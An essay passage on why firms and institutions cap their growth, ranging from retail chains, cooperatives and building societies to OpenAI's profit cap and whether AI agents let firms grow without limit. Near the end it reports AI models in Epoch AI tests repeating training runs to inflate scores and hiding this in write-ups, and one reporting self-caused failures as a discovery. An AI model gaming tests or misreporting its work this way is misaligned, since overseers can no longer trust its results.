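The spread of American retail chains is the best-known case of competition removing organizations that stop growing. Panle Jia's *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (2008) studied discount stores between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. In her model, chains and smaller shops decide whether to operate in a county based on which competitors are there and, for chains, how much they save by having several stores close together. She estimated that the presence of a chain store makes roughly half of the other discount stores unprofitable, and that Wal-Mart's expansion accounted for about 40 to 50 percent of the net change in the number of small discount stores over the period.

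Something else must explain the rest of that change, and about half the stores could still make money even in a market with a chain. But a single competitor that drives half the stores in a trade out of business is much harsher than anything Alchian's loafing runners would face.

*Mom-and-Pop Meet Big-Box* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Krizan, 2010) used records of individual stores in one metropolitan area to study which shops suffer when a large store opens or grows. Employment growth fell substantially at independent shops and small chains, but only when the large store was in the immediate area and in the same detailed line of business. A big hardware store, for example, would hurt the hardware shop down the road but not the bakery next door or a hardware shop across the city.

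Small chains suffered more than shops with a single location, which casts some doubt on the idea that growing makes a firm safer. Perhaps a chain of four shops sells much the same goods as the large store but is too small to buy them as cheaply, while a single shop may depend more on customers who know the owner. If so, growing a little could be riskier than either staying at one shop or growing large, though the study doesn't show why the chains did worse.

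Neither study separates owners who were content to stay small from owners who had tried to grow and failed. The discount shops in Jia's study may have closed because they were small, and many of their owners might have wanted to grow as large as Wal-Mart. The studies therefore show how large rivals affect small firms in general, but not whether contentment made things worse for some of them. Finding that out would take something like the early survey of new owners, repeated in towns where a chain later arrived.

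### What protects a small firm

An organization that stops growing can survive competition mainly because further growth may not lower costs. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a firm reaches its lowest average cost. Where this scale is low, large firms can't undercut small ones for long.

In the plumbing business, an owner with n plumbers made a profit of 60n − 5n² thousand dollars, with each plumber bringing in $60,000 after wages. Suppose rivals expand and new firms open, so fees fall. An owner who could earn $80,000 as an employee will normally leave if the business pays less than that. Firms therefore stop entering when a business of the most profitable size makes just $80,000, which happens when each plumber brings in $40,000. That size is now four plumbers, down from six. The contented owner with three plumbers makes $75,000 instead of $135,000.

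So heavy competition has cost this owner $60,000 a year and shrunk the rivals to nearly the same size. The business survives if the owner would rather make $75,000 independently than $80,000 working for someone else. The owner may no longer be content, though, since they used to want $130,000.

Suppose the trade changes, and every firm needs equipment that costs $325,000 a year. By the same reasoning, competition lowers the amount each worker brings in to $90,000, and the best size is nine workers. A business with three workers loses $100,000 a year, which is too much for an owner to accept for the sake of being their own boss.

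A firm can also survive by selling something slightly different from what its rivals sell. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry in which every firm has its own version of the product. Firms enter whether or not there is any profit to make, pick an output at random, stick to it, and leave when their money runs out. In the long run, the surviving firms produce less than the minimum efficient scale, the output at which cost per unit is lowest. A firm producing that much could sell it all only at a loss.

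A hypothetical bakery can sell q thousand cakes a year at 20 − q dollars each, and each cake costs it 4 + 64/q dollars to make. A factory could make cakes for under $6, but this bakery's customers live in one neighbourhood and like its particular cakes. The bakery breaks even selling 8,000 cakes a year at $12 each, but it would lose $4,000 a year if it expanded to 10,000.

The bakery would also lose $4,000 a year at 6,000 cakes. Small firms can therefore survive in Luo's model, but once enough competitors have entered, only firms that happen to produce the most profitable amount remain. An owner who chooses to bake slightly less fails, as does one who bakes too much. This result depends on low entry costs, a very long time, and a steady supply of new firms close enough to take each other's customers. Without nearby competitors, the owner of a village's only bakery can bake less than the most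 profitable amount for decades and stay in business.

Local demand shelters many owners from distant competitors, almost as in that village. Somebody with a burst pipe wants a plumber within the hour, so a large firm in another city is no threat unless it opens a branch, and head office then has to find and supervise a manager for it. The difficulty of delegating therefore keeps some owners from expanding and also protects others from larger firms. Trades such as dentistry and car repair combine local demand with this difficulty. Small shops lost much of their protection when customers became willing to drive to bigger ones.

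Finally, an owner can keep a firm going by accepting less pay. Costs in these examples include a normal salary for the owner. If the baker counts $50,000 of their own pay as a cost but is happy with $46,000, the bakery can go on making 6,000 cakes a year. Alchian's rule that a firm needs a positive profit is then too strict, because the owner covers the loss by taking less pay. Half of the new owners in Hurst and Pugsley's study named reasons for starting a business that had nothing to do with money, and such owners might accept this.

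A profit-seeking rival will struggle to drive out such an owner, because the rival will leave a market that the owner is still glad to be in. But the owner can subsidize the business only up to a point. The baker might give up $4,000 a year, and perhaps $15,000, but not the $100,000 that the plumbing business would lose once everyone needed expensive equipment. This protection may also end when the baker retires, because the next owner may want the full $50,000.

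## Institutions that cap their own size, and how long the caps last

A baker's wish to stay small lasts only as long as the baker does, but some institutions have size limits that outlive their founders, because a charter or law sets them or because the people who could lift them have little reason to. The history of these institutions shows whether people keep the limits when expansion becomes easy or profitable.

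### Worker cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm, usually have one vote each, and share what it earns. In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward worked out what size such a firm would choose if its members wanted as much income per person as possible. (A 1977 collection reprints the article, Ward's *The Firm in Illyria*.)

Suppose a firm with L workers takes in 1,000√L a week and has fixed weekly costs of 4,000. If the workers share the rest equally, each gets (1,000√L − 4,000)/L. A new member helps pay the fixed costs but also takes a share. Income per member peaks at 62.5, when there are 64 members. An owner who pays a wage of 50 would keep hiring up to 100 workers, when the last worker brings in only 50.

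The cooperative could admit another 36 people, who would each earn 60 instead of the 50 they could get elsewhere. But the 64 existing members would each drop from 62.5 to 60, so they vote against expanding, even though it would raise the combined income of all 100 workers.

| Situation | Cooperative's members | Income per member | Conventional firm's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64 | 62.5 | 100 |
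| Price of the product rises 20% | 44 | 90 | 144 |
| Fixed costs rise to 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| New firms enter until the conventional firm makes no profit | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The model's most notorious prediction, in the second row, is that the cooperative shrinks when business improves, because there is more income to protect from newcomers. The last row matters more for how long limits last. The two kinds of firm differ in size only while there is a surplus to share, so they are the same size once competition has removed it.

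Real cooperatives mostly don't shrink when business is good, although the theory predicts that they will. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, compared about 2,000 Italian cooperatives with over 150,000 conventional workplaces between 1982 and 1994. When a firm's sales were temporarily 10 percent above normal, conventional firms employed almost 4 percent more people and cooperatives about 2.5 percent more. Pay rose by about 1 percent in the cooperatives and by less than half a percent in the other firms. So members take part of the gain as income instead of hiring more people, but they don't cut jobs. Pencavel and colleagues point out that the theory clearly predicts shrinkage only when labour is the firm's only input. Fixed costs had almost no effect on employment in either kind of firm, and they concede that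 it takes a generous reading of their results to find support for the theory's prediction about fixed costs.

Cooperatives aren't especially small either. Pérotin's *What do we really know about worker co-operatives?* reports that the median cooperative in the Italian data had 153 employees in 1994, while the median conventional firm had 72. In France in 2013, 1.1 percent of worker cooperatives had at least 250 employees, compared with 0.5 percent of all employers. The difference may be partly because cooperatives start larger, since many countries require a minimum number of founders. These figures don't show that members welcome growth, but we would expect them to reflect Ward's incentive if it were strong.

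Cooperatives face a greater threat from their own members, who can lift the limit on size and profit by doing so. The 64 members in the example could hire 36 outsiders at a wage of 50 without giving them a share, which would raise each member's income from 62.5 to 65.6. Income per member would rise further each time an employee replaced a retiring member, and the last remaining member would earn 1,050. The firm would then be a conventional one with a single owner. Economists call this process degeneration.

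Pérotin reports several cases of degeneration, in which worker cooperatives replace members with hired non-members, particularly in the United States. Most European cooperatives have rules against this, which the cooperative movement itself often asked legislators to pass. In France, non-members share in the profits too, so members save less by hiring them instead of admitting new members. Many cooperatives in France, Italy, Spain and Britain also have an "asset lock". If the cooperative closes, any assets left after it pays its debts go to another cooperative or a charity, so members can't get rich by winding it up. A study of French cooperatives found no degeneration.

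An organization bound by rules like these can still expand through subsidiaries the rules don't cover. The cooperatives in Spain's Mondragon group require at least 75 percent of their workers to be members, but the group expanded quickly by adding ordinary subsidiaries. By 2015 it had 110 cooperatives and 289 subsidiaries, and only about 40 percent of its 80,000 workers were members. Mondragon has been trying to turn some of the subsidiaries into cooperatives.

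Cooperatives also survive at least as well as other firms. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (2013) examined records of Uruguayan firms, excluding the very smallest, and found that worker-managed firms were 29 percent less likely to close in a given period. Pérotin notes that the whole advantage came from services, and that in manufacturing and transport both kinds of firm had the same risk of closing.

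### Universities that turn applicants away

Yale admitted 1,346 new undergraduates in 1979 and 1,360 in 2015, though applications rose from 9,331 to 30,932. *Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?* (Blair and Smetters, 2021) found that Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale together increased their enrolment by 7 percent between 1990 and 2015, while the least selective quarter of American colleges grew by 61 percent. The governors of a rich private university set its enrolment limit and can change it, since no law stops them from admitting more students.

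A preference for being small doesn't seem to explain why elite colleges grew so slowly. When Blair and Smetters compared only colleges that were no larger than Harvard in 1990, the elite ones still grew much more slowly than the others. Stanford had also grown by over 250 percent between 1920 and 1970, so it had no long tradition of staying the same size.

Blair and Smetters think prestige explains why selective universities have not expanded to match demand. In their model, a university that cares only about how able its students are will admit a larger share of applicants as demand rises. Its admission rate falls only if it also cares about how it compares with rivals. Suppose two universities each admit 2,000 of 30,000 applicants, or 6.7 percent. If one admits 2,300, its rate rises to 7.7 percent and it looks less exclusive than the other. If both admit 2,300, their rates stay equal. Blair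 and Smetters therefore suggest letting universities agree on minimum enrolments that increase over time, much as countries agree on limits for carbon emissions.

Blair and Smetters infer elite universities' taste for prestige from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is the weak point of their argument. These universities might instead care more than others about staying as they are, and Blair and Smetters admit that in some sense the universities must. But Yale's one recent expansion fits the prestige account well. In 2017 it raised enrolment by 15 percent, and so many people applied that its admission rate still fell, from 6.8 to 6.7 percent.

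If these universities cap enrollment for prestige, their ambition is not bounded, because competition to be more selective than rivals has no end point. Fixing the number of undergraduates also does not limit the endowment, and Blair and Smetters mention building a "war chest" as one reason a university might want prestige.

### Companies that belong to a foundation

Some founders give their company to a foundation, a legal body that has no owners and whose main duty is usually to preserve the business. Carlsberg, Bosch and Ikea are owned this way. According to Thomsen's *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy* (2013), such companies account for 5 to 10 percent of Denmark's economy but most of its stock market's value and most of its corporate research spending.

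These foundation-owned companies are often very large. Their founders limited who could own the business and, indirectly, how much risk it would take. These limits are unusually hard to lift. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) explains that German law makes it extremely difficult to change a foundation's charter after the founder dies, and that state authorities check whether the foundation is following it.

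Block and Fathollahi matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with other companies of similar size in the same industries, and compared their growth from 2010 to 2019. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew 2.33 percentage points a year more slowly. If an ordinary company's sales grew 5 percent a year, they would more than quadruple in thirty years, while those of a foundation-owned company growing at 2.67 percent would slightly more than double. The gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies, which suggests that foundations mainly avoid bursts of risky growth. The two groups did not differ in how fast they added staff.

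Danish foundation-owned companies grow more slowly than others but tend to last longer. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) estimated that 30 percent of them survive beyond the age of forty, compared with 10 percent of other companies. Foundation-owned companies also rely less on debt. Their ratio of equity to assets is about 11 percentage points higher, which fits the earlier argument that firms with larger reserves last longer.

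The comparison is biased in favor of foundations, as Thomsen and colleagues explain. A founder typically hands over a company to a foundation when it is about thirty years old, so companies that failed before then never appear in the foundation-owned group. To correct for this, they looked only at companies that had reached thirty. By the age of sixty, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones.

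That is a large difference, but I doubt that foundation ownership caused all of it. Founders probably give foundations companies that are already sound and cautious. Thomsen and colleagues also count a company as gone if another company absorbs it, and a foundation whose charter requires it to keep the business will rarely sell. When the researchers compared foundation-owned companies with family firms, the difference in the yearly risk of closing or being absorbed was too small to distinguish from chance.

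### Building societies that became banks

The first British building societies are the clearest example of bounded ambition among these institutions. In the late 18th century, small groups of well-paid workers pooled their savings until every member had a house, and then dissolved the society. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell report in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* that by the 1840s societies were taking deposits from people who didn't want a house, and that the first permanent society opened in 1845. A permanent society always has new savers and new borrowers, so it never reaches a point where it would dissolve.

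The permanent societies kept other limits. They were mutuals, owned by their savers and borrowers, and could not sell shares on the stock market. The law also required them to keep at least 75 percent of their assets in home loans and to raise at least half of their funds from members. Then the Building Societies Act of 1986 allowed a society to become an ordinary bank if its members voted to.

Members had a strong reason to convert their societies into companies. A member who leaves a mutual society takes only their own savings, but when a society converts, its members become shareholders and share the reserves built up by earlier generations. Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion in reserves accumulated over a century. Each member would get about £1,000, and someone who joined last month could get as much as someone who had saved there for forty years. The Independent reported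 that thousands were rushing to open accounts at societies they expected to convert. Some societies raised their minimum deposit to as much as £5,000 to keep them out. The magazine The CFO put the total paid to savers at around £35 billion.

Managers proposed nearly all the conversions, saying that their societies needed access to capital and the freedom to compete with banks. But The CFO pointed out that Halifax, the largest of them, soon planned to return £1 billion to shareholders, which is odd for a company that had just converted to raise money. Shiwakoti and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that directors' pay rose steeply after conversion, and they regard higher pay as one of the main motives. Managers' general desire for growth may also have contributed. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, rejected the idea that mutual ownership had become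 obsolete. Changes in the mortgage market gave societies a choice of strategies, and only a few small ones taken over by larger companies had no real alternative.

Ten of the fifteen largest societies converted between 1989 and 2000, taking about 80 percent of the industry's assets with them. None is still independent. The BSA, the societies' trade body, lists what became of each. Other companies took over four of them as part of the conversion, and the other six floated on the stock market. Barclays bought Woolwich in 2000, Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland in 2001, and the Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National in 2004. The financial crisis ended the independence of the other three. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008 and Bradford & Bingley's mortgages that September, and Santander bought Alliance & Leicester in October. Lloyds took over the merged Halifax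 group in January 2009.

Before they converted, these societies raised about 75 percent of their funds from ordinary savers. Within three years that share fell to 69 percent, about the same as at the big banks. They borrowed the rest from financial markets, which can stop lending overnight. The converts' return on equity was 26 percent, almost double that of the societies that stayed mutual, but they also set aside more for bad loans. The journalist David Prosser wrote in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers* that the old promises about more flexible business models seemed unconvincing after the crisis.

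Giving up the limit does not fully explain why the ten converted societies disappeared. Seven of them had merged or lost their independence before the crisis began, usually because a bigger bank wanted them. Staying mutual did not guarantee safety. Dunfermline, a Scottish society that never converted, failed in 2009 after losses on commercial property. But the mutuals as a group survived the crisis, and in 2017 they still held about 18 percent of British retail deposits and 22 percent of outstanding mortgages. BSA's *Mergers and conversions* records that in 2025 one of them, Coventry, bought the Co-operative Bank. That bank's parent group had earlier absorbed another mutual, Britannia, which had taken over the branches of the converted society Bristol & West.

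No society has converted since 2000. From 1997 the remaining societies made new members sign away any windfall from a conversion to charity, so people no longer had a reason to join just to vote for one. Most of the remaining societies were also too small to survive as separate banks, so the charity clause may not be the only reason conversions stopped.

### Partnerships that sold shares

Until 1970, the New York Stock Exchange did not let its member firms sell shares to the public. Investment banks were partnerships or private companies, and they could grow only as fast as their owners' money and their lenders allowed. After the exchange relaxed the rule, the banks went public in waves. Goldman Sachs, the last of the big ones to do so, stayed private until 1999.

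Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, explain both why the partnerships lasted and why they ended. Advising a company on a merger used to depend on skills that a young banker could learn only by working beside an older one. A partner whose money was tied up in the firm had good reason to train successors, because the firm's reputation after they took over would affect the value of that stake. Computers and new financial theory then let banks buy or write down much of this skill, and raised the size at which a bank worked best. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* also makes this point, but finds that the greater complexity of the new banks damaged their relationships with clients.

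The limit on capital did the partners little harm when their main product was good advice, but it became a serious disadvantage when trading and technology required billions.

Goldman's partners argued for more than a decade about whether to take the firm public. According to Goldman Sachs' *Commemorating the 25th Anniversary of Our IPO*, some feared for the firm's culture, while others thought the need for capital decided the matter. The first reason listed in the prospectus for selling shares was "to secure permanent capital to grow". Partners' money is not permanent, because they take it with them when they retire. According to Goldman Sachs' website, the sale raised $3.66 billion for 15 percent of the company.

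The partners also stood to gain personally, because those who hold stakes when a firm goes public can sell a claim on profits that later partners would otherwise have earned. Building society members faced the same temptation, though the partners had at least spent their careers building the business. Public ownership did not make the banks safe. Of the five big independent investment banks at the start of 2008, only Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were still independent a year later.

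### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers have also set limits on themselves, and in both cases the people who set the limit later changed it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it announced that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff and could not raise that much as a charity. It set up a company, under the non-profit's control, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap limited payouts but not OpenAI's size, and OpenAI introduced it in order to grow.

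By December 2024, OpenAI was saying that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. Investors also had leverage, because a 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued that a profit cap had made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors.

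In April 2025 a group that included former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan, because they thought it would put investors' interests above the non-profit's purpose. The following month OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the non-profit's control but kept its proposal to end the profit cap. The restructuring went through in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

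Whether the non-profit lost by this change depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors to take $1 trillion in total before the non-profit got anything. If the company ends up worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now have a stake worth $130 billion. If it ends up worth $4 trillion, the non-profit would have received $3 trillion and would now have about $1 trillion. The non-profit therefore gains if OpenAI is merely very successful, and loses most if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the cap was meant for.

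Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had therefore held back the first version of Claude in 2022. It released Claude once other companies' public models had nearly caught up. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models required.

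In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The new policy separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic still promises regular public reports on risk, but no longer promises to stop alone whenever its safeguards are inadequate. *TIME* reported that the company would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the technology. He worried that danger could now build up gradually without setting off any alarm.

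Kaplan's argument may well be right, but it would apply to almost any promise of restraint made by one company in a race. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The promise would have been hard to keep mainly in the situation that led Anthropic to withdraw it, with powerful models arriving before adequate safeguards and rivals unwilling to wait. Anthropic also had money at stake, having raised $30 billion from investors earlier in the month it withdrew the promise.

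### Why some limits lasted

| Institution | Did those who could lift the limit gain by it? | Need for outside capital | Legal obstacles | Effect of rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cooperatives with asset locks | Little | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Mostly lasted |
| Elite universities | No, they would lose prestige | Low | None | Favoured the limit | Mostly lasted |
| Foundation-owned companies | Very little | Low | Very strong | Moderate | Lasted |
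| Building societies before 1997 | Yes, members and managers | Disputed | Weak after 1986 | Moderate | Ten of the largest converted |
| Building societies since 1997 | New members could not | Disputed | Stronger | Moderate | Lasted since 2000 |
| Investment banks | Yes, the partners | High | None after 1970 | Strong | Gave way |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Yes, investors and staff | Very high | Some | Strong | Gave way after six and a half years |
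| Anthropic's promise to pause | Probably | Very high | Weak | Strong | Gave way after two and a half years |

The entries are rough judgements, and eight cases are too few to separate four causes that tend to occur together. The first column still seems the most informative. Limits gave way where the people who could lift them stood to gain personally. The building societies come closest to a test of this, because the law and the competitors stayed much the same while the charity clause removed the windfall for newcomers. Elite universities face no legal obstacle to lifting their limit, which has lasted because the people who could lift it would lose by doing so.

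Need for capital comes next, but it is easy to overstate. Goldman and OpenAI wanted far more money than their existing owners could supply. Halifax also argued that it needed capital, but then gave money back. A company that says it must abandon a limit to raise funds may be telling the truth, but its managers and investors may also want the limit gone.

Law helps a cap last most when someone outside the institution enforces it. German authorities can hold a foundation to a dead founder's wishes. The attorneys general had some power over OpenAI because it was a charity. OpenAI tried to remove the non-profit's control, then restored it after talking to them, and that control was the part of its structure that survived. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its scaling policy, which its board could amend.

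Rivals can also defeat the purpose of a limit. Anthropic's promise was meant partly to reduce a danger to everyone, but a rival that went ahead could create the same danger. Such a limit becomes less worth keeping as others abandon it.

Alchian's warning about long-lived firms applies to all of these cases, because failed institutions are harder to find. Suppose a thousand institutions cap their size in the same year, and each year 3 percent of the remaining ones close or abandon the cap. After a century, about 48 remain. They will be old, respected and easy to study, while most of the other 952 will have left few records. The figures for foundation-owned companies have this problem even after Thomsen and colleagues' correction, and any list of admired family firms or ancient colleges would have it too.

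But the record also leaves out some successes. Early building societies that dissolved after housing all their members did what they had set out to do, yet they don't appear in lists of survivors.

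## Whether AI removes the limits on organizational size

The Indian textile owner who had no sons or brothers ran only one excellent factory because he had nobody he trusted to run a second. If an AI agent could do a plant manager's job, he could run as many copies of it as he could pay for. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". If they are right, and those obstacles keep most organizations small, then organizations staffed by AI agents should grow much larger, except where the owners are content with their current size.

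### Copying a manager

Copying AI managers would end the scarcity of managerial talent that limits firms in Lucas's model. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work, but it sets out the argument for very large firms well.

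Penrose's limit would loosen too, because a copy starts work with everything the original has learned. This also favours large firms, which can spread the cost of training over more copies. If training an agent to understand a business costs $10 million, that comes to $1 million per copy for ten copies, but only $1,000 per copy for 10,000. Firms can't spread the cost of training a person this way. A copy would still have to learn about anything the original had never seen, such as a new country's customers.

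AI might also reduce the loss of control between layers of an organization, and in Williamson's theory even a small reduction allows a much larger firm. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI could do this by automating reporting, and could let each supervisor direct more people. A head office could also send the same instruction, word for word, to every agent at once.

Getting information back up is harder. Nobody at the top can read everything that a million agents do, so something has to condense it, and condensing loses detail. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss among the drawbacks of using many agents, along with handing work from one agent to another, gradual changes in meaning, and the need for checking. Repeated summaries could still distort information, as repeated copying turned Bartlett's drawing of an owl into a cat, though a supervisor with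 enough computing power could check the original.

Distrust is the limit that AI is least clearly able to remove. An owner has to get to know each human manager, but could examine an AI agent once and then copy it. In the delegation model, this would raise α, the efficiency of delegation. But Hadfield and Koh also point out that developers cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimizing. Even a careful examination can miss how the agent behaves in untested situations.

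### How many agents one person can direct

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which workers do the routine jobs and pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". A worker with knowledge z can handle a fraction z of problems. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The solver is fully occupied with n workers when

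h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

Better agents greatly increase the span of control. If answering each request for help takes a tenth of a person's time, that person can direct 50 agents that solve 80 percent of their problems themselves, 200 that solve 95 percent, or 1,000 that solve 99 percent.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, so an AI solver could never help an AI worker that was stuck, and no firm uses AI for both roles. Agents work under a person, advise people, or work alone. Ide and Talamàs therefore do not predict giant automated hierarchies. Patel imagines a firm whose AIs are not all equal, because the central AI learns from all the copies and gets far more computing power than any of them. Whether AI hierarchies are worth building depends partly on how much better an agent becomes when a firm spends more on running it.

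The model also gives a reason an organization might not bother to expand. Computing power is so plentiful that some agents have to work alone, and any firm can rent them. Competition then raises the rent until it equals what an agent produces by itself. A firm could easily rent a thousand more agents, but would make no extra profit. To gain from growing, it would need something that rivals can't rent, such as its own data.

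*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as AI improves, the best span of control can fall before it rises. This could happen, for example, if AI takes the easy work first. If human workers can solve the easiest 80 percent of problems and AI takes over the easiest half, the workers can solve only 60 percent of what is left. They then pass up 40 percent of their problems instead of 20 percent, so a solver who spends the same time on each one can direct 25 workers instead of 50.

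### Checking the work

The formula assumes that workers know when they are stuck and ask for help. If an agent makes mistakes without noticing or reporting them, the supervisor has to check everything. If checking each agent's work takes 5 percent of the supervisor's time, the supervisor can direct at most 20 agents, even if they get 99 percent of the jobs right. So the number of agents a person can direct depends heavily on how quickly someone can check their work.

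Checking was unusually cheap in the best-documented case of one person directing many agents. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at the busiest times, and merged the new version after 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

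Within two minutes of the full run starting, some agents were disrupting others' work by issuing commands that set aside or discarded changes in the files they all shared. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. He also assigned each agent that wrote code at least two reviewers, who saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. Much of the organization was therefore made up of agents checking other agents' work, as is true of staff in many human organizations.

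When something went wrong, Sumner mostly changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. He could work this way because Bun already had automated tests, which made over a million checks of the program's behavior. The new version still introduced 19 known bugs, which his team has since fixed. The port shows that one person can now direct work that used to take a small team a year, at least when the goal is to reproduce something that already exists.

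Agents did much worse on a task with no such answer key. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently developed and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

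Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. The researchers had to check every result. A textile owner would have the same problem with a manager who inflated his figures, and would have to supervise him even if he never stole any yarn.

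In a second test, Epoch AI tried the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models met 65 percent of the standards expected of employees, and did better on well-defined tasks than on those needing judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. However, Epoch AI has handed part of its basic chart-making to Fable 5.1, because the model usually gets a chart right the first time.

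*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from research where it isn't. Agents' failures at such research may not last long, since Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. For now, these failures suggest that AI loosens the limit on management time first in work that a machine can check.

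### Limits that copying doesn't remove

Even perfectly reliable agents need computers, electricity and money to pay for both. These inputs limit how fast an organization can grow, much as training does in Penrose's theory. They don't obviously set a maximum size, because an organization that earns enough can keep buying more.

Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has fifty branches and can survive losing five in a year. If each branch has its own human manager, with an independent 2 percent chance each year of making a ruinous mistake, the chance of more than five failing is about one in 2,000. If copies of one agent run all the branches with the same 2 percent chance, all fifty fail together one year in fifty. The average number of failures is the same, but the company run by copies needs far larger reserves to be equally safe. It could use several different models instead,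 but it would lose some of the savings from copying.

Hadfield and Koh give the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of how automated systems can amplify a shock. Trading algorithms probably worsened the crash, which cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Someone also has to be accountable for what AI agents do. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or organization. They warn that this would need new law, because few legal systems hold anyone liable for actions they could not have foreseen. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that the organization whose AI does a task may not be the one that has to defend the result. If the law required a qualified person to approve each medical diagnosis or bridge design, the number of qualified people would again limit a firm's growth, however many agents it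 could run.

Customers may impose the same limit. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a client who lets a law firm use AI only if the expected benefit exceeds the perceived risk, which grows with the value of the case. If AI saves the client $2,000 and the client fears losing 1 percent of the case's value, the client will accept AI only in cases worth less than $200,000.

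Finally, owners still have to control whoever runs the firm. Patel thinks this would become harder, because the AI in charge would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Copying could therefore solve the problem of trusting middle managers while making it harder to trust the chief executive.

### Why cheaper coordination can shrink a firm

AI could reduce both of the costs that Coase compared, the cost of managing an activity inside a firm and the cost of buying it outside. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them very cheaply. That would make it easier to buy from other firms.

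The table shows what each change would do to the restaurant that bought its bread, in yearly amounts.

| What AI does | Saved by avoiding a supplier | Cost of managing each further activity | Activities taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $4,000, $8,000, $12,000… | 2 |
| Halves the cost of managing | $10,000 | $2,000, $4,000, $6,000… | 4 |
| Halves the cost of using suppliers | $5,000 | $4,000, $8,000, $12,000… | 1 |
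| Halves both | $5,000 | $2,000, $4,000, $6,000… | 2 |

If both costs fall equally, the restaurant saves money and stays the same size. Otherwise, the effect on size depends on which cost falls faster, and this probably differs between industries. *Going Headless?* (2026) predicts that customers' agents will assemble services from several suppliers, so customers will have less reason to buy a complete package from one firm. *The Headless Firm* predicts that better control will support large integrated firms where knowledge changes slowly, while cheaper markets will break firms up where it changes fast, as in medicine or software.

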